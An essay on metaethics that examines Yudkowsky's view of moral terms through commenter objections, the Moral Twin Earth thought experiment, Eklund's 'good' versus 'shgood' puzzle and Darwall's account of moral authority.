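Both have a point, as an example from *The Meaning of Right* shows. Suppose some people can't count but can see at a glance what remainder any group of objects leaves when divided by five. Seventeen apples look the same to them as two apples do. The remainder isn't marked on any apple, but if one of these people says that seventeen apples have remainder 2, she is right, and anyone who says 4 is mistaken.

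Now suppose another people see remainders after division by seven. To them, seventeen apples have remainder 3. They are also right, and this is not a matter of opinion. But neither people can find a reason in the apples to care about fives rather than sevens.

On Yudkowsky's view, the fact that a rescue was good may be stance-independent even by Cuneo's test, because a full account of what makes it good can mention the child's survival and leave out what anyone thinks about it. But our use of "good" for rescues rather than for something else does depend on our attitudes. Roko was asking for objectivity about which things deserve the word, and Yudkowsky doesn't offer that.

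Another commenter, Manon de Gaillande, pressed the point with an imaginary AI whose only goal is to fill the universe with paperclips. One could tell it that "good" means "maximises paperclips", and that it should stop worrying about minds that prefer to save children. This would reassure the AI as much as Yudkowsky's essay reassures us. The pill raises the same difficulty, because Yudkowsky imagines it before he takes it and so can say that something other than morality would then control him. A person who took it in infancy would use "right" for what the pill made her want, and could say the same about an antidote. The sceptic worried that an upbringing works like the pill, only more slowly.

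### Bob, Sally and disagreement

A commenter called Richard raised a different objection. When Bob says abortion is wrong and Sally says it isn't, they disagree. But if Bob's "wrong" refers to Bob's list and Sally's refers to hers, both may be telling the truth. Sally would not deny that Bob's list forbids abortion, and Bob was not talking about hers. Richard concluded that Yudkowsky had not analysed morality.

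One reply is that Bob and Sally have the same list. Larry D'Anna, another commenter, argued that whatever makes us respond to moral arguments is a complex adaptation, and so must be much the same in everyone. *The Meaning of Right* similarly claims that when two people argue about what is right, each may be roughly guessing what they would both believe if they knew every fact and had a million years to think. If so, "wrong" means the same thing for Bob and Sally, and at least one is mistaken.

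D'Anna's own example did not support him. He first said that abortion is only a factual dispute about souls, and that nobody who knew the facts could disagree. After Richard pointed to stronger arguments on the other side, D'Anna read one and decided that its mistake was in its moral reasoning, not just its facts.

The reply is weaker still for values that come from reinforcement. Natural selection may well have given everyone the same ability to learn from praise and punishment, but people with the same ability can learn different things. Learning by the same process therefore doesn't show that Bob and Sally share a list. They must also be open to the same arguments in the end, and someone whose upbringing was thorough enough may not be. The child's inborn dislike of other people's distress gives some reason to expect agreement about cruelty, but much less reason to expect it about abortion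 or what a seller must tell a buyer.

Allan Crossman offered another reply. Two children may argue about whether strawberry or chocolate ice cream is better because both wrongly think there is a deep fact about it, and perhaps moral disagreements are like that. This explains why Bob and Sally think they are contradicting each other, but it is awkward for Yudkowsky because it seems to concede Mackie's point about ordinary moral claims.

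People with different lists may also not disagree about any fact. A commenter called steven gave the example of an AI that wants paperclips and one that wants pencils. The two AIs could agree about everything that would happen to a piece of metal and still fight over it. Such conflicts are real, but Richard could say that an argument about abortion is not just a struggle over what will happen.

### Moral Twin Earth

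In the early 1990s, the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised a thought experiment that further challenges these replies. They adapted it from Hilary Putnam, who imagined a Twin Earth where the clear liquid in the rivers is a chemical other than H<sub>2</sub>O. If people there call it "water", their word refers to that chemical. When a visitor from Earth says "Water is H<sub>2</sub>O" and a local says "Water isn't H<sub>2</sub>O", they are talking about different liquids, and once they realise this they have nothing to argue about.

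On Moral Twin Earth, people use "right" and "wrong" much as we do, to decide how to act and to praise and blame one another. But suppose our use of these words depends on the consequences of actions, while theirs depends on whether actions break certain rules. Horgan and Timmons explain the difference by saying that Twin Earthlings feel guilt more readily than we do and sympathy less readily. An Earthling says it is right to break a promise to save a stranger, and a Twin Earthling says it is wrong.

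Most people think the two would still disagree about whether to break the promise after a linguist explained that their moral words refer to different things. If moral words worked like "water", that explanation could end the dispute. Horgan and Timmons used this argument against realists such as Richard Boyd, who thought "good" refers to whatever property causally regulates our use of the word. It threatens Yudkowsky's view in the same way, because he also thinks the reference of "right" comes from something in the speaker that could have been different.

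Yudkowsky cannot appeal to shared human psychology here, because the people on the two planets have different psychologies by stipulation. The thought experiment is about what our words mean, so he would not answer it by replying that no such people exist. If "right" can mean the same on both planets despite this difference, then it does not stand for a list in the speaker's head.

The reply about conflict is more convincing. When the Earthling and the Twin Earthling seem to disagree, part of what we notice is that they cannot both get their way. But this conflict cannot be the whole explanation if a Twin Earthling who will never meet us, and whose promises do not affect us, still seems to disagree with us.

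It is uncertain how far we should rely on the impression that these speakers disagree with us. The impression is strong for the Twin Earthlings, who feel guilt and keep promises, but weaker for the paperclip AI, which hardly seems to have an opinion about abortion or promises. Perhaps the more we expect our reasons to move someone, the more they seem to disagree with us. If so, the impression partly reflects what we expect from a conversation, and Yudkowsky can explain it without supposing that everyone uses "good" to refer to the same thing.

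### "Good" and "shgood"

Suppose Yudkowsky is right. In the village across the river, where parents praise successful lies, people use the word "shgood" just as we use "good", to decide what to do, praise their friends and bring up their children, but they apply it to clever deceit. The truthful child can show that honesty is good, and the man who sold her the lame horse can show that his lie was shgood, without either of them making a mistake. She may still wonder whether to do what is good or what is shgood.

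The philosopher Shamik Dasgupta uses the invented word "shgood" to raise the question in a 2020 draft. *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (Eklund 2026) restates a version of it from Eklund's 2017 book, *Choosing Normative Concepts*, in terms of what we ought to do and what we ought\* to do. If the child says she has a reason to act on what is good, the seller can say he has a reason\* to act on what is shgood. Like the two reward functions, each standard comes out first when judged by its own criteria.

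The seller must be doing more than playing a game with nasty rules. McPherson, in *Choosing Normative Concepts*, a review of Eklund's book, illustrates this with a character called Bad Guy, who has bad motives and does bad things. If his favourite words only described the rules of a horrible game, we could criticise him for choosing to play it. The puzzle arises because his words have the same *normative role* as ours, which means roughly that he uses them to settle what to do and to criticise people who do otherwise. McPherson sees an alarming symmetry here, since whatever we say against him in our words, he can say against us in his.

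Eklund distinguishes a *mere* realist, who thinks there are objective facts about what we ought to do, from an *ardent* realist, who also thinks that reality itself favours doing it. A mere realist can accept without alarm that there are equally objective facts about what people ought\* to do. Yudkowsky is in much the same position, since he calls his metaethics objective but not universal. An ardent realist also wants to say that our words are privileged, but Eklund doubts that she can say what she means by this. If "privileged" means "the ones we ought to use", then the seller's words are privileged\*, meaning the ones we ought\* to use. If it describes some ordinary feature of the words, the child can accept that "good" has that feature and still ask why it should decide how she acts.

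An ardent realist may appeal to the structure of the world. Some words seem to match real divisions in nature. "Gold" picks out a real kind, while a word for things that are either gold or bought on a Tuesday would not, and this is not just because we find Tuesdays irrelevant. Perhaps "good" similarly matches a real division in value and "shgood" does not. Dasgupta calls such divisions "normative joints" and argues that we would not be bound by them even if they existed.

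To see why this is plausible, suppose philosophers discovered a normative joint and it matched "shgood", so that clever deceit fell inside it. The child would learn something surprising, but it is hard to believe that she should start lying to her friends. *The Meaning of Right* argues similarly that if a great light in the sky told us that happiness is bad and that we should kill babies, we would still have to decide whether to obey it. If discovering that the joint matched "shgood" would give the child no reason to lie, then her reason to be honest doesn't seem to come from a joint that matches "good".

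The realist can reply that this discovery is impossible because a normative joint is by definition whatever we have most reason to follow, but this definition uses her word "reason", and the seller has a counterpart, "reason\*". Eklund also objects that one property could be more fundamental than another yet matter less to how we should live. McPherson, who has some sympathy with ardent realism, thinks the appeal to special normative properties deserved more than the single paragraph Eklund's book gives it.

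Eklund takes another way of breaking the symmetry more seriously. Perhaps any word with the normative role of "good" must refer to the same thing, whoever uses it. "Shgood" would then just be the villagers' word for goodness, and they would be mistaken to apply it to deceit. This would also explain why people on Earth and Moral Twin Earth disagree. But it is hard to see how using a word to guide action could fix what it refers to. Most theories of reference also bring in causes or descriptions, which can differ between the villages. Even if the theory were true, Eklund thinks a similar problem might arise with a community whose words had no exact counterparts in our language but guided their lives just as fully.

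In another paper, Eklund argues that the normative pluralism of the philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane, who compares ethics with mathematics, leads to the same challenge. The comparison helps show why the challenge is uncomfortable. Geometers who discover that different axioms describe different spaces can study them all without having to ask which are correct, but the child selling her own horse has to either tell the buyer about its bad leg or keep quiet.

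Eklund suggests that the further question of which words to live by may be an illusion. If it is, the child has already used every relevant consideration, so she has not failed to find an answer. But she also has to accept that the seller is in the same position.

### Whether anyone must listen

Suppose the seller understands all this and tells the buyer, "I agree that what I did was wrong, but I go by what is shwrong." On Yudkowsky's view, the buyer said something true about him when she called his action wrong, and he has admitted it. She may still feel that she was doing more than describing him.

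Thomas Hobbes distinguished command from counsel, which we give for the hearer's benefit. The philosopher Stephen Darwall uses a similar distinction to explain moral obligation. If a man is standing on your foot, you can point out that the world would contain less pain if he moved. You can also tell him to get off. When you tell him to get off, you claim an authority over him, and he wrongs *you* if he ignores it. A theory on which people with different values are pursuing different things seems to leave out this authority. On such a theory, they are like a buyer and a seller, who can only inform, bargain with or fight each other.

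Stance-independent values would not automatically supply what is missing, which is the standing to demand that others do what is good. Suppose pleasure were the only good, whatever anyone thought about it. The buyer could then tell the seller that his lie had reduced the total amount of pleasure, and the seller would be mistaken to deny that this was bad. But the buyer would still only be giving him information. A neighbour who spends his savings on lottery tickets is also making a mistake, and it doesn't follow that we may order him to stop.

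Authority might come instead from rules that people with very different values all have reason to commit to. Suppose two peoples want the same valley, each for a purpose the other cannot respect. The valley is worth 100 to each, war would destroy 60 of that, and each has an even chance of winning. Fighting is then worth 20 to each side on average, while dividing the valley equally is worth 50. Both have a reason to commit to dividing it, whatever they plan to do with the land. If one side later breaks the agreement, the other can appeal to a rule that both had reason to accept, not only to its own wishes.

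The buyer can use this argument with the seller, who also has to trade with strangers, but it is weaker against people who don't need her cooperation. For example, a side that is certain to win the valley in a war that would destroy only 10 gets 90 by fighting and 50 by dividing the valley. We could reply that fair rules are the ones people would choose without knowing which side they were on. But someone who knows he is on the stronger side may ask why he should care what he would have chosen in ignorance.

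*The Meaning of Right* describes a small case of the same kind, in which three people find a pie and one of them, a psychopath, insists on having all of it. Yudkowsky says that the fair division is still a third each, because "fair" does not mean "what everyone thinks is fair". The other two are right if they say so. They may also get their shares by bargaining with him or outvoting him, but neither would make him share their values.

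The slaveholder's son is in the same position as the psychopath. Yudkowsky can say, as Street could not, that the son ought to free the slaves whatever his father taught him to care about. That is true in our sense of "ought", and in the slaves' sense if they mean what we do. The son may agree and still have no values that would lead him to free them.
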